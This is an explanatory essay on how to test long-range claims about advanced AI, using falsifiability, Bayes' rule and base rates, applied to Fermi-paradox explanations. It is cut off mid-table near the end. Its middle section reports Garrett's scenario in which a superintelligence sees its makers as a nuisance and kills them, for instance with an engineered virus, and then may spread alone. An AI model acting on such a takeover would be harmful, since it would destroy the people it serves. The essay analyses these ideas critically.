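# Testability and base rates in long-range arguments about advanced AI

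## What it takes to test a claim about something that has never happened

A claim is testable if some possible observation would count for or against it. Most scientific claims are easy to test because the events they describe recur and leave records. Claims about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often concern events that have never happened, that could happen only once, or that would take place around other stars, so they can't be checked in the usual way, by waiting for more cases. Many people still hold confident views about them. A few tools from the philosophy of science and statistics help to work out what evidence could bear on these claims.

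Consider three claims:

- AI destroys most civilisations.
- Superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental work) would kill everyone.
- An AI will do task X by date Y.

To check the claim about task X, a judge needs a description of the task and the date by which it is supposed to be done. The claim about superintelligence describes a clear outcome, but nobody would survive to record it, and people dispute whether any earlier event could refute the claim. Testing the claim about civilisations would require evidence from other planets, and astronomers have not found any civilisations there.

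### Falsifiability and the problem of blame

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) based his account of science on falsifiability. He called a claim falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to his youth in Vienna, where he encountered the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler and heard Einstein lecture. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's theory predicted different values for how far the sun shifts the light of distant stars. When Arthur Eddington measured the shift during the eclipse of 1919, the result had to count against at least one of the two theories.

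Popper could think of no human behaviour that would refute psychoanalysis. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. An analyst can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, so neither could count against the theory. For Popper, observations support a theory only if people make them to test it, having agreed beforehand what result would refute it.

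Whether a claim can be refuted depends largely on its form. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but nobody can refute "unicorns exist", because there may be a unicorn somewhere people have not looked. "An AI will one day do X" is like the unicorn claim, because however many years pass without it happening, it may still happen later. "No AI will ever do X" is like the swan claim, so a sceptic who says "never" can be proved wrong, while an enthusiast who says "eventually" cannot be unless he adds a date.

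In practice, a failed prediction seldom settles whether a hypothesis is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments and background conditions. When a prediction fails, physicists learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found Uranus straying from the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, so astronomers postulated another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury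 and the sun. Vulcan turned out not to exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced that theory.

Popper accepted such rescues provided the new assumption led to new predictions that could also fail. The Neptune hypothesis let astronomers calculate where to point a telescope. He complained that the Marxists of his day blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions they meant or what anyone should expect next. Imre Lakatos doubted that even the Neptune case was a decisive test. He argued that if the search had failed, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids and kept Newton's theory. In his view, a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions surrounds every major theory, and scientists give the theory up, if they ever do, when the research built on it gradually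 stalls.

Both sides of an argument about AI can add assumptions to explain a failed prediction. Suppose someone who expects superintelligence soon predicts that AI will do task X by date Y, and it doesn't. She may blame a shortage of chips. Popper's condition then requires her to make a further prediction that follows from this explanation, such as that progress will speed up within a year of new chip factories opening. Or suppose an AI does X on time and a sceptic objects that it had memorised the answers. If so, it should fail on new problems, which anyone can set to test the objection.

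### Evidence by degrees

Most evidence neither refutes a claim nor proves it. It makes the claim somewhat more or less probable, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, i.e. the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, their notes for a statistics course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derive it in this form:

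posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. Odds of *q* correspond to a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*).

Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and another gives it 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Both then see something that is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The first person's odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%, and the second's rise to 3 to 1, or 75%. The first moved by about two percentage points and the second by twenty-five, but both multiplied their odds by three, as Bayes' rule requires. The remaining gap is due entirely to their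 different starting probabilities. Five such observations in total would bring them to 71% and 99.6%, provided that the observations are independent of one another both if the claim is true and if it is false.

Now suppose the observation is equally probable on either claim. The ratio is 1, so she stays at 1% and he stays at 50%. This happens whenever both sides expect the same thing. If two people are equally sure that AI systems will write better software next year, and disagree only about what will happen in twenty years, then better software next year gives neither a reason to change their mind.

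An observation can fit a claim without supporting it. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a crime scene where two people left blood, one of type O, which 60% of the local population have, and the other of type AB, which 1% have. A suspect, Oliver, has type O. If Oliver was there, the probability of finding these two types is the probability that his companion had type AB, which is 0.01. If two strangers left the blood, the probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. Dividing the first probability by the second gives about 0.83, so the match is weak evidence *against* Oliver's presence. For a suspect with type AB, the same calculation gives a ratio of 50, which favors his presence.

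Falsification is the limiting case of this arithmetic. If a claim strictly rules out an observation, the likelihood ratio is zero and so is the posterior. The ratio stays above zero when the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions that might be false. Suppose these assumptions have an 80% chance of holding, and the prediction fails whenever they do not. The prediction then has a 20% chance of failing even if the claim is true. If failure has a probability of 80% on the rival claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.25, and a failed prediction lowers a person's confidence in the claim from 50% to 20%, which is well short of a refutation.

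### Where a prior comes from

Bayes' rule leaves open what the prior should be. People often start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates this with a misjudgement of his own. About a year after assembling a team to write a textbook, he asked its members how long a finished draft would take. Their answers, according to LitCharts, ran from 1.5 to 2.5 years. He then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, about other teams that had tried something similar. As Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly, Fox estimated that 40% had failed and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Fox also rated the present team slightly below average. Yet moments earlier, as Collins points out in *The outside view*, he had given much the same estimate as everybody else. The book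 took eight years, and nobody ever used it. Fox's survey was hardly scientific, but it was a better guide than anything the team had inferred from its outline and draft chapters.

Base rates are calculated from past cases. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so anyone who wants a base rate for what would follow has to use a wider reference class, perhaps earlier technologies or encounters between species, and the answer depends on which class they choose. Everyday questions raise a milder version of this problem. A woman who wonders how long she will live belongs to many classes, such as her age group, her country, and people who do not smoke. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, remarks that all the relevant evidence ought to determine the right class, but that it is unclear what counts as relevant without appealing to probabilities.

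### Four obstacles

A claim about something unprecedented can be hard to test because the event is unique or far in the future, because the claim's terms are undefined, or because the event would leave no one to observe the outcome. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Popper thought that we cannot prophesy the course of history because it is unique. He argued that scientists mostly make conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and human society has none of these properties. He added that a trend is not a law, since it may reverse when conditions change, and that no society can predict its own future knowledge. These are good reasons to distrust anyone who extrapolates a rising curve to predict the date of superintelligence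 as confidently as astronomers predict an eclipse. They have less force against a forecaster who gives that date a probability of 30%. Because the event is unique, we can judge whether 30% was the right figure only from the forecaster's record over many questions, not from the single outcome.

Evidence about events that are distant in time or space is late or scarce. Everyone now arguing about the year 2300 will be dead before their claims can be checked. Other civilisations are also distant in space, so astronomers have to rely on technosignatures, which are observable traces of technology such as radio signals or the waste heat of very large structures.

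Undefined terms are the obstacle that people can remove themselves. If two people mean different things by a machine that "matches humans", they may agree about everything the machine did and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. They need an operationalisation, a definition precise enough for an agreed judge to say whether the event has happened. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the literature on extraterrestrial civilisations, calls the insistence on definitions misleading, because biologists study life without a precise definition of it. He has a point about research, where a rough idea is enough to decide where to look, but two people who have made a bet need a more precise definition.

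Claims about an event that would kill everyone are also hard to test because people can observe only histories in which someone survives. The resulting bias is called an observation selection effect. Hanson (1998) illustrates it in *The Great Filter* with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the person almost always fails. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the 100-hour lock takes no longer than the 10-hour lock. Someone who saw only the successes could not tell from these times how hard the hardest locks were, and humans have the same problem when they look at their own evolutionary past.

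A record of survival also calls for caution. Ćirković suggests that more than sixty years without nuclear destruction provide a "vague Bayesian argument" against the idea that civilisations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. The argument weakens to the extent that a nuclear war would have left nobody alive, because survivors would see the same unbroken record whether the danger had been slight or severe.

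### Untestable claims and false ones

A claim is untestable in principle if every possible observation is equally likely whether the claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1). It is untestable now if some observation would bear on it, but nobody can make that observation yet or nobody has thought of it. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun was at first untestable in this second sense. In Popper's view, it made no predictions that could have refuted it, and astronomers found ways to test it only later. Testable claims can also be false, such as the claim that the planet Vulcan exists.

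Popper never held that unfalsifiable claims are meaningless, and he allowed that they can be useful. A claim's being untestable in principle is also not a sign that it is false. If no observation could bear on the claim, none could bear on its denial, so we would have to count both as false.

Whether an untested claim deserves a probability depends partly on what a probability is. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) includes among the possible meanings the frequency of observed data and the state of a person's belief. An event without precedent hardly has a probability if probabilities are frequencies, but it can have one before anybody tests the claim if they are degrees of belief. Popper would have objected, since he denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable. But people must often decide how much to spend on a precaution before the evidence arrives. They have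 to weigh the chances, and stating a probability at least lets others see how they did it. Without evidence, though, that probability depends entirely on the prior, so a person at 1% and a person at 50% have nothing to bring them together until somebody finds an observation about which they make different predictions.

### The silent sky

The claim that AI destroys most civilisations is one proposed answer to an older puzzle. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why no visitors had come from other stars. Ćirković reduces the argument to two premises: there are no extraterrestrials in the solar system, and they have had more than enough time to come. Estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy range from one million to 100 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older. Ćirković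 notes that the paradox also depends on further assumptions, including that visitors have left no traces, that life arises by natural processes and that there is nothing special about the Earth. The absence of visitors is in effect a failed prediction, and Duhem's difficulty applies because the absence alone does not show which of the premises or assumptions is wrong.

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation to stimulate discussion at the first scientific meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. The Drake equation gives *N*, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, as a product of seven factors:

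N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

- R is the rate at which stars form in the galaxy.
- fp is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- ne is the average number of planets, for each star that has any, on which life could exist.
- fl is the fraction of those planets on which life appears.
- fi is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- fc is the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology.
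- L is the length of time for which they remain detectable.

Astronomers can estimate the early factors in the Drake equation from observation. For the factors covering life, intelligence and technology, the only known case is the Earth, and it is subject to a selection effect because nobody could have asked the question on a planet where life never began. There is no completed case for L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, which AI would shorten if it destroyed civilisations.

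The economist Robin Hanson drew a conclusion about humanity's future from the absence of visible alien civilisations. Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, defines the Great Filter as whatever obstacles stop dead matter from evolving into a civilisation visible on astronomical scales. His 1998 essay lists nine steps in that process: a suitable star system, a self-reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage, and an explosion of colonies across space. Biologists have plausible accounts of each past step, and technological optimists have a plausible account of the step to come, but nothing in the visible universe seems to have completed them all, so at least one of these accounts must be wrong. Humanity has already been lucky if the very improbable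 step is in the past, but its prospects are bleak if that step is still ahead. Hanson therefore regards evidence of life elsewhere as bad news, because the easier the early steps turn out to be, the more of the filter remains. His argument needs the auxiliary assumption that some members of a long-lived civilisation would spread and visibly alter what they reached. Hanson defends it by pointing out that a few colonists are enough, even if everyone else prefers to stay at home. If the assumption is wrong, civilisations could be common and long-lived without being visible to us, and their apparent absence would be no reason to fear for humanity.

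## The claim that AI explains why we see no other civilisations

Artificial intelligence is one candidate for the Great Filter. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) argues that civilisations build superintelligent machines before they settle other planets, and usually die out as a result within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable by radio. If so, only one or two civilisations would be transmitting in the galaxy at any time, and astronomers would be unlikely to notice them.

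Garrett, a radio astronomer at the University of Manchester, assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the galaxy and that they develop AI, and then superintelligence, early in their technical history. He describes two ways this could destroy them. In the first, which does not require superintelligence, rival groups use AI in their weapons and defence systems, the machines make decisions faster than anyone intended, and a conflict escalates into a nuclear war that destroys both the machines and their makers. In the second, a superintelligence comes to see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save them, because biological beings think slowly, are hard to maintain and are badly suited to harsh environments.

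Settling several planets would give a civilisation some protection. If AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure, and the civilisation could test new systems on an isolated outpost first. But Garrett thinks this protection usually comes too late. AI improves mainly through computation, while spaceflight has to overcome limits on energy and materials. He cites predictions that machines will surpass human intelligence within a few decades, and thinks a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries.

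The base rate behind this argument comes from one civilisation, whose history is unfinished. Humans have neither built a superintelligence nor settled another planet, so nobody knows which will come first even for humans. Garrett generalises from the human case because the laws of physics make space travel difficult everywhere. That is true, but the difficulty varies. A species on a small planet with weak gravity and a habitable neighbour would find settlement easier than humans do, and a species that distrusted computers might take thousands of years to develop AI.

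### What the silence constrains

Garrett inserts his lifetime of 100 to 200 years into the Drake equation as *L*. He takes the first three factors, which are astronomical, to multiply to about 0.1 per year, so that a planet suitable for life forms roughly every ten years. For the next three, which cover life, intelligence and technology, he adopts a combined value of 0.1, which he describes as highly optimistic. This gives

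N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

or between one and two civilisations. Humanity is one of them, so we would have at most about one neighbour in the whole galaxy.

He concludes, carefully, that this is "not inconsistent with" the failure of searches so far. But many other combinations of values are equally consistent with it. Garrett himself notes that biologists favour values for the life factors many orders of magnitude below 0.1. If we keep his astronomical value and vary the rest, these lifetimes all give a single civilisation:

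| Combined value of the life, intelligence and technology factors | Lifetime L that gives N = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 years |
| One in a thousand | 10,000 years |
| One in a million | 10 million years |
| One in a billion | 10 billion years |

The silence constrains the product of the factors in the Drake equation, not *L*, the length of time civilisations last, by itself. Suppose civilisations typically last one million years. If the other factors multiply to 0.1 new civilisations per year, there should be about 100,000 in the galaxy now, and their apparent absence is strong evidence that civilisations do not last that long. If they multiply to one in a million, there should be only about one, and the silence is no reason to think that anything destroys civilisations. Whether the silence is evidence about AI therefore depends on how hard it is for life and intelligence to arise. Sandberg,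 Drexler and Ord have argued that this is uncertain enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising.

Radio searches also provide less evidence than their long record suggests. Garrett points out that large telescopes observe only a tiny part of the sky at a time, so they would probably miss a handful of civilisations scattered across the galaxy. This helps to explain why a galaxy with one or two civilisations would seem silent to us, but it also means we can't tell from the silence whether there are two civilisations or several.

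Humans have been broadcasting powerful radio signals since about 1930. If we are typical, Garrett's estimate of how long civilisations last implies that we will stop before about 2130. A thriving human civilisation in 2200 would be a counterexample, but it would not refute Garrett's claim, which is about "almost all" civilisations.

### Civilisations that go dark

In *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) offers a different explanation of the same silence. A civilisation might last billions of years, but its technology might be detectable to human astronomers for only a small fraction of that time. He therefore replaces *L* in the Drake equation with τ (tau), the length of time a civilisation is detectable with our present instruments.

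To estimate τ, he represents a civilisation's level of technology by a single number *K*, which grows exponentially:

K(t) = K₀ e^(αt)

Here *K*₀ is the starting level and α is the rate of growth, equal to ln 2 divided by the time *K* takes to double. Below a level *K*min, a civilisation's signals are too weak for us to detect. Above *K*max, it uses methods that our instruments cannot pick up. The time it takes to get from one level to the other is

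τ = (1/α) ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Garrett assumes that *K*max is a million times *K*min. Since a millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, τ is simply twenty times the doubling time. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, a short restatement of the model, gives these values:

| Type of growth | Doubling time | α per year | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, as before industry | 100 years | 0.007 | about 2,000 years |
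| Moderate, as in the late twentieth century | 25 years | 0.03 | about 500 years |
| Rapid, as in the early AI era | 5 years | 0.14 | about 100 years |
| Driven by superintelligence | under 1 year | 1 or more | under 20 years |

The result does not depend much on the assumed factor of a million, because even a factor of a thousand million million is only about fifty doublings.

The mathematics is sound, but it is unclear what *K* measures. Garrett takes the first two doubling times from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing, and chooses five years as a reasonable figure for the third. The model does not show that a civilisation becomes undetectable when its knowledge has grown a millionfold. His main evidence is the history of radio on Earth. Between about 1930 and 1990, a few powerful transmitters sent out the narrow-band signals that astronomers usually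 look for. Since then, large numbers of weak digital devices have replaced them. That phase lasted about sixty years, whereas the model gives 500 years for the rate of growth at the time. Earth also remains detectable in simulations Garrett cites, where a sufficiently advanced receiver could still pick up the combined emissions of our mobile networks and radar.

With rapid growth, τ is about 100 years, the same as the lower of the two lifetimes in Garrett's 2024 paper. Substituting τ for *L* in the same equation gives the same answer, about one detectable civilisation. In the first paper the other civilisations have died, while in the second they may be numerous and thriving. A search for radio signals can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it would probably find nothing in either case. Garrett therefore goes too far when he calls the silence evidence of "extreme technological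 disparity".

To distinguish a civilisation that has gone radio-silent from one that died young, astronomers need a sign of technology that lasts much longer than τ. Garrett recommends looking for waste heat, because the energy a civilisation uses must eventually leave as heat, whatever its technology. Very large structures around stars would also be visible for a long time. Waste heat without radio signals would be good evidence that a civilisation had gone silent instead of dying young. A structure could outlast its builders, so its heat would not prove that anyone was still alive, but a civilisation that could enclose a star had probably survived its first two centuries of radio. Finding no heat would be less conclusive, because a surviving civilisation might use little energy.

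### An AI that outlives its makers

An AI that killed its makers might carry on without them. Garrett says that a superintelligence would probably not need biological beings to exist, and that a civilisation of machines would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. It is then hard to see why we observe no other civilisations. Nuclear war could destroy both the makers and the AI, but a virus would leave the AI unharmed. Garrett treats the absence of civilisations that use the energy of whole stars or galaxies as further support for a filter. In his conclusion, both the makers and their machines perish, but he does not explain what happens to a superintelligence that has defeated its makers.

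If *N* is 0.01 *L*, as Garrett estimates, a new technical civilisation appears about once a century. At that rate, ten million have appeared in the past billion years. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about ten million years. If only one civilisation in 100,000 had left behind an AI that spread, a hundred such AIs would have set out, and nearly all would have had time to cross the galaxy. For the sky to look empty, almost every one of the ten million AIs must have failed to outlast its makers, stayed at home or spread without leaving visible traces.

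This problem is much smaller if intelligent life is rare. With the life factors at one in a million, only about a hundred civilisations would have appeared in the same billion years, and it is easier to believe that none of them left an expanding AI. But if civilisations are that rare, we can explain the silence without assuming that AI destroyed any of them.

Katja Grace made this objection before Garrett's paper, in a 2010 blog post, *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. A filter has to stop civilisations from becoming visible, and an AI that takes over everything within its reach would make them more visible. One reply appeals to an observation selection effect. If such an AI had reached the Earth long ago, humans might never have evolved, so we were bound to find ourselves in a region that none had reached. This can explain why our own surroundings are untouched, but not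 why we see no such AI in distant galaxies, unless it expands so fast that it arrives soon after its light does. Hanson and three colleagues develop that possibility in a model of expanding civilisations.

The objection is no reason to think AI is less dangerous. Suppose that every superintelligence spreads visibly, whether it has killed its makers or still works for them. An empty sky then suggests that nobody within view has built one. It isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do to its makers, because a friendly one and a hostile one would be equally visible, making the likelihood ratio between them 1. An empty sky is evidence about AI's danger to its makers only if hostile and friendly AIs differ in how visibly they spread.

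### Other explanations of the same silence

Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggest that the machines survive but do not want to expand. They expect machines to overtake biological intelligence within a few centuries and then last, perhaps for billions of years. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that natural selection made biological creatures competitive, but that machines designed by other machines need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives".

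Their argument assumes that selection stops once machines take over, but selection does not require biology. If some machines copy themselves and travel, they will soon outnumber those that stay at home. Hanson's reply to the idea that civilisations prefer to stay at home also applies here, since a few exceptions are enough to fill a galaxy.

Rees and Livio make some claims that a discovery could refute. They expect that any intelligence we find will be electronic and will have left its home planet. Garrett, by contrast, notes that searches are more likely to find civilisations that develop slowly, because these are detectable for longer. By his figures, a slow civilisation is detectable for 2,000 years and one driven by superintelligence for 20. If only 1% of civilisations were slow, they would still make up about half of those detectable at any moment. We might therefore learn from the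 first signal which expectation was better, provided astronomers could work out what had sent it. Rees and Livio also say that we won't be able to fathom the motives of such machines, and no behaviour could be evidence against that claim.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov thinks that AI would dissuade its makers from expanding. He published the idea in May 2026 in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become too complex for their members to govern, so they hand more of their decisions to AI. A rational AI would advise them against spreading across the galaxy if they had wanted to do so mainly for prestige or romance.

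Ivliev, an independent researcher with a doctorate in mathematical economics, replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation confined to one place could lose everything in a single disaster, so an AI that cared about its survival would want copies of its knowledge, and perhaps of its genomes, near other stars. He considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which is very little for a civilisation with industry in space. He expresses the decision as an inequality:

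pV > c

Here *p* is the probability per billion years of a disaster that would wipe out a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is tiny, Ivliev thinks at least some civilisations would send them. The inequality leaves out the chance that the backups fail or become rivals. Ivliev does discuss the danger of probes that copy themselves without limit, and expects a careful AI to restrict them. But a civilisation that had barely survived its first superintelligence might not want to leave another one unsupervised around a distant star.

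His own explanation of the silence has two parts. The first is a filter. He thinks no old, stable civilisation within reach of the solar system ever developed "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning industry in space that AI can run, repair and extend with little help from living beings. The second is that civilisations which do develop it expand quietly, using small probes that lie dormant for long periods and produce little waste heat.

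The two parts are awkward to test together. An ancient probe on the Moon would support the second part but refute the first, since it would show that an old civilisation had reached us. If searches find nothing, Ivliev takes this to strengthen the first part, but the second remains untested because there was nobody nearby to expand quietly. His theory as a whole rules out, or at least makes very unlikely, a civilisation that spreads conspicuously across a galaxy.

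In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) argues that civilisations die out because they have too few children. The global fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan extrapolates the decline to 1.5 in 2100 and eventually to about 1.35. On this projection, the population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, drops to a billion by 2300, and falls below 10,000 soon after the year 3000. He expects other intelligent species to follow the same path once they have medicine, contraception and comfortable lives.

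Unlike most explanations of the silence, this one makes a prediction about Earth that people can check within a lifetime. The United Nations projects a fertility rate of 1.8 in 2100, and a study in *The Lancet* projects 1.66. The actual rate will show which forecast was more accurate, but it will be little help in predicting the rate in the year 3000. Dougan argues that no advanced economy has reversed the decline, but rich countries have had low birth rates for only a few generations, and he is extrapolating over dozens.

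Dougan also has to explain why machines do not carry on after their makers have gone. He answers that they never become conscious and remain tools, which stop working when nobody needs them. His evidence is that we do not see them "colonising the universe", as he thinks we otherwise would. This inference works only if other civilisations have existed and built advanced machines, which is part of what he is trying to establish. It also assumes that a machine must be conscious to colonise anything. A probe would have to navigate, mine, build and repair, and he gives no reason to think that an unconscious machine could not do these things.

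### Looking for heat and artefacts

Astronomers can look for the waste heat of very large structures and for old probes inside the solar system. Both searches give more direct evidence about these explanations than listening for radio signals does.

| Explanation | If astronomers found large-scale waste heat from technology | If they found an ancient alien probe in the solar system |
|---|---|---|
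| Garrett, 2024: civilisations die young | Counts against it | Little effect, unless the probe could repair or copy itself |
| Garrett, 2025 and 2026: they go dark | Supports it over early death | Compatible with it |
| Rees and Livio: machines live quietly | Compatible with it | Compatible with it |
| Popov: AI advises against expansion | Counts against it if the heat comes from many stars | Little effect, since one probe is not an empire |
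| Ivliev: expansion is rare and quiet | Counts against the claim that it is quiet | Counts against the claim that no old civilisation could reach us |
| Dougan: populations dwindle and machines stop | Counts against it if machines built the source after their makers had gone | Little effect, unless the probe still worked |

Garrett's first explanation does little to account for the absence of probes, because a civilisation can launch one before it dies. Humans sent spacecraft out of the solar system within a century of their first strong radio broadcasts.

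The largest search for heat from whole galaxies is the Ĝ survey (G-HAT). A civilisation that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation, so the galaxy would look dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Griffith and colleagues (2015) used observations from the WISE satellite to check about 100,000 galaxies. They found none in which a civilisation was turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could exceed 50%, but dust warmed by young stars produces the same glow.

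This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that civilisations are common and that AI usually spreads conspicuously. If those galaxies resemble ours and Garrett's optimistic factors are right, about a trillion civilisations have appeared in them over the past billion years, and none has led to the takeover of nearly all the starlight in its galaxy. Either civilisations are far rarer than that or such takeovers almost never happen, and the survey can't show which. It also couldn't have detected a civilisation that used 1% of its galaxy's light, and Ivliev rightly says that it doesn't count against quiet expansion.

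Project Hephaistos looks for the same effect around individual stars in our galaxy. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors surrounding a star, would absorb some of the star's light and glow in the infrared. In *Project Hephaistos – II*, Suazo and colleagues (2024) examined about five million stars and found seven candidates, all red dwarfs. Later that year, Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources very close to the positions of three of them. The sources were probably distant, dusty galaxies that lay behind the stars and supplied the extra infrared light. The three astronomers calculated that such galaxies are common enough to account for all seven candidates.

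A confirmed Dyson sphere would have been a serious problem for Garrett's 2024 explanation, because we should not expect to find one if the galaxy has only one or two civilisations at a time, each lasting no more than 200 years. Ruling out a candidate does little to support his explanation. Dyson spheres would also be absent if no one capable of building them had ever evolved, or if civilisations lasted for millions of years without needing that much energy.

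Searches for probes have barely begun. In 2013, the physicist Paul Davies and his colleague Robert Wagner suggested searching photographs of the Moon for alien artefacts, since objects can survive there for a very long time. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) raises the possibility of using AI models that have already identified debris from human missions in images from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. Ivliev counts the lack of any known artefact as evidence that no old civilisation has expanded this far. This evidence is weak for now, because nobody would have noticed the kind of probe he describes. Each pixel in the orbiter's sharpest images covers about half a metre, so a dormant 10-kilogram probe might appear as a single dot.

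## How uncertainty about the origin of life changes the Fermi paradox

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that we never had good reason to expect signs of alien civilisations, so their absence is not puzzling. People who use the Drake equation usually enter a single best guess for each factor, even though these numbers are very uncertain. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges instead and found that our galaxy could easily contain no civilisation but ours. If so, we don't need to suppose that aliens hide or destroy themselves to explain why we haven't seen them.

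### Nine uncertain factors

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around any one star. If each factor is 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so we should expect 100 civilisations. The probability that there are none is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Now suppose we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with all values equally likely. Each factor still averages 0.1, and the average number of civilisations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of cases.

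A few low factors can make the product tiny. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 instead of 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.1. If all nine are 0.2, it rises to 51,200. Half of the random draws of the factors give an expected number below nine, but a minority give numbers high enough to keep the average at 100.

If we knew the expected number *N*, the probability of an empty galaxy would be almost exactly e^(−N). Since we don't know it, we have to average that probability over all the values *N* might have:

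P(empty) = E[e^(−N)]

The E stands for the average. When *N* is 100, e^(−N) is practically zero, but when *N* is 0.1 it is about 0.9, and it gets closer to 1 as *N* shrinks. The answer therefore depends mostly on how likely *N* is to be below about 1, and the mean of *N* gives very little information about that.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, explains this with a coin. God tosses it, and makes ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, yet nobody who sees an empty sky should be amazed, since it just means that the coin landed tails. (Averaging in this way would not lower the probability of a single event, because there the average of the uncertain probability is already the answer.)

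Alexander thought the paper had settled the matter. A commenter in *dissolving the fermi paradox and what reflection it provides*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone had made the mistake. The commenter said that after Hart drew attention to the absence of extraterrestrials in 1975, most researchers responded that they might have been wrong about the probability of life. That is the right sort of response, even without a formal calculation, but it doesn't establish how surprised we should have been or how far to revise each factor.

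### Published estimates

Estimates of *N* vary widely. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (Prantzos, 2013) lists early estimates of two million civilisations (Cameron, 1963), one million (Sagan, 1963) and fewer than 100 (von Hoerner, 1962; Jones, 1981). Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of estimates, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million, a span of 11 orders of magnitude. Of these, 64% are above 100, and taking any of those at face value would make the silence almost impossible to explain.

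The three authors then drew one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean of *N* was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the combinations gave an *N* below 1. They treat that 30% as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, since the exact calculation differs by only about one percentage point. In 10% of combinations *N* was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe.

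This method uses disagreement among researchers to measure ignorance. It would understate the ignorance if the researchers all shared the same assumptions, and overstate it if some of their numbers were never serious estimates.

### Fifty orders of magnitude

For their second calculation, Sandberg and colleagues chose ranges of their own:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
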